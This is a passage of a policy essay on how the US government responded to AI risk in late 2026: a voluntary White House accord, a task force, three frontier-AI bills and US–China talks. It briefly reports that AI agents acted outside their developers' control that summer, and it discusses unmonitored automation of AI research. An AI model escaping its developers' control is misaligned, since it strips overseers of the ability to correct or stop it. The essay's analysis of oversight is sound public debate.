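In the incidents of summer 2026, AI agents acted outside their developers' control and whistleblowers came forward. These incidents were closer to evidence of misalignment than to news about a rival. Many people responded by asking for oversight, which fits the table of triggers.

On 16 September, a coalition organized around safety and consumer groups wrote to Senate leaders, arguing that voluntary agreements are inadequate without binding federal standards. The coalition wanted the government to set those standards and require independent audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter, whose signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group.

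Some senators favored stronger measures. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, the Republican John Kennedy was preparing a bill for a "kill switch", and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. The House had made slightly more progress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills got through committee that summer but none had reached the full House by mid-September. One of them would require developers to report incidents and submit to outside audits.

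The White House chose to rely on a promise from AI companies. On 29 September, Trump and senior executives from leading AI companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it, agreeing to use outside auditors and independent board oversight, and to try to stop their AI from hacking into systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the accord mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Dario Amodei called the agreement only "a start".

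The coalition and the White House had both endorsed independent audits within two weeks of each other, but only the coalition wanted to require them. The incidents seem to have influenced what the accord covers, and politics seems to have influenced how strong it is. The administration was trying to build data centers quickly, and AI executives and investors were among the largest donors to a political committee aligned with Trump. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million in 2025. But 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. A voluntary accord let the President respond to voters without asking much of the industry.

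The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". In Aschenbrenner's forecast, officials who talk about superintelligence have come to believe that it is near. Federal officials may now use the phrase without believing that, because it also covers ordinary AI, such as a chatbot that helps people renew a passport.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had done more than anyone to raise the alarm about Mythos, sounded calmer in an interview on 2 October. He criticized alarmism and said America must not lose its lead to China, because it would then lose leverage in negotiations. Amodei and Sam Altman had both called for frontier AI development to slow down. *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes his reply, "They should slow down." This is less helpful than it sounds, because a company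 that slows down alone mostly just loses customers to a competitor. He did add that the government had to be "prepared for every occasion".

Bessent's remarks partly support Deogin's critique. Officials did talk about AI as a national contest, which made them reluctant to slow AI down. But they used the contest mainly as a reason to leave companies alone. Deogin expected it to lead to an emergency program, which would have required money from Congress and cooperation from the companies.

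The administration kept working on the subject. On 4 October, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It began work with a 120-day clock ending in February 2027, and told AI companies to report rogue behavior by their systems. It warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

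In December the task force set dates for the accord. By the end of the month, each company has to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and publish a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could comply by hiring an auditor on the last day of December and giving it very little to review.

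### Three bills and a long wait

Congress had more serious proposals by early December. Three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | What stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
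| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organizations | A company needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on the pace of AI development, and liability for a model's unintended actions |

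The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the central danger in both scenarios. It would cover models that companies use internally, and the government's AI testing center, CAISI, could limit how quickly capabilities grow. CAISI could also require companies to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research, which would in effect let it forbid them from fully automating that research. No earlier bill had directly addressed such automation.

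Its weakness is the timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace METR estimated in November, the length of tasks that AI can do would double five times in those 18 months, from 27 hours to about 860 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work. If *AI 2027* is approximately right, the rules would take effect after the intelligence explosion they are meant to slow.

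Passing a law is also politically difficult. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill still needs the President's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer.

A weak law might also prevent a stronger one, because legislators who have just passed one AI law may feel they have dealt with the problem. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this could happen with a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October. He thinks the draft could also make it legally harder than it is now to block a dangerous model.

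### Talking to Beijing

Neither scenario predicts that a frightened US government would begin by negotiating. In September 2026, however, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement, according to Voice of America's report on the meeting.

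An unwritten promise about military decisions is much easier to agree to than a slowdown, because neither government has to give up chips or let inspectors into a data center. Still, two leaders who thought only one of them could survive a contest over superintelligence would have less reason to set up a channel for incidents. The talks are weak evidence of cooperation, but somewhat better evidence that neither side had fully adopted the view Deogin feared.

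Under Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023, companies generally need a security assessment and must register their algorithms before offering chatbots to the Chinese public. AI output must also respect "core socialist values". These rules are closer to licensing than anything in American law, but Beijing adopted them largely to control information.

### Control one case at a time

The American government did not nationalize the AI companies in 2026, since they still own their models and choose what to build. Officials remained interested, though, and were setting deadlines for the companies eight months after Mythos appeared.

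Licensing is a closer fit. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) describes an "ad hoc licensing regime", and Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. But a drug company knows which trials the Food and Drug Administration expects and that competitors must meet the same standard, whereas an AI company in late 2026 faces classified tests under a voluntary scheme and doesn't know whether the Commerce Secretary will impose export controls. In Rinehart's words, a model is secure "when the government says so". This approach is better described as "case-by-case control", with a layer of self-regulation added in September.

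This arrangement lets the government act within a day, without knowing in advance which skill will turn out to be dangerous. But a company can't easily tell a safety decision from a punishment. The Stimson Center warns that officials could use such controls to discipline companies that defy them, a reasonable concern after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. It adds that foreign customers who can lose access to American AI overnight may turn to Chinese models.

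The Stimson Center would rather put effort into making computer systems harder to attack than into restricting models. The administration has instead proposed cutting $700 million from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, in 2027. Restricting a model for a few weeks can also make systems safer by giving people time to repair their software, but only if they make the repairs. The Center concedes that holding back Mythos may have been right.

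Controlling releases also does little about a model a company keeps for itself. A company that used an unreleased model to automate its own research could satisfy the export controls and the voluntary testing scheme. To comply with the accord, it would need only an auditor, a safety team and some standards of its own.
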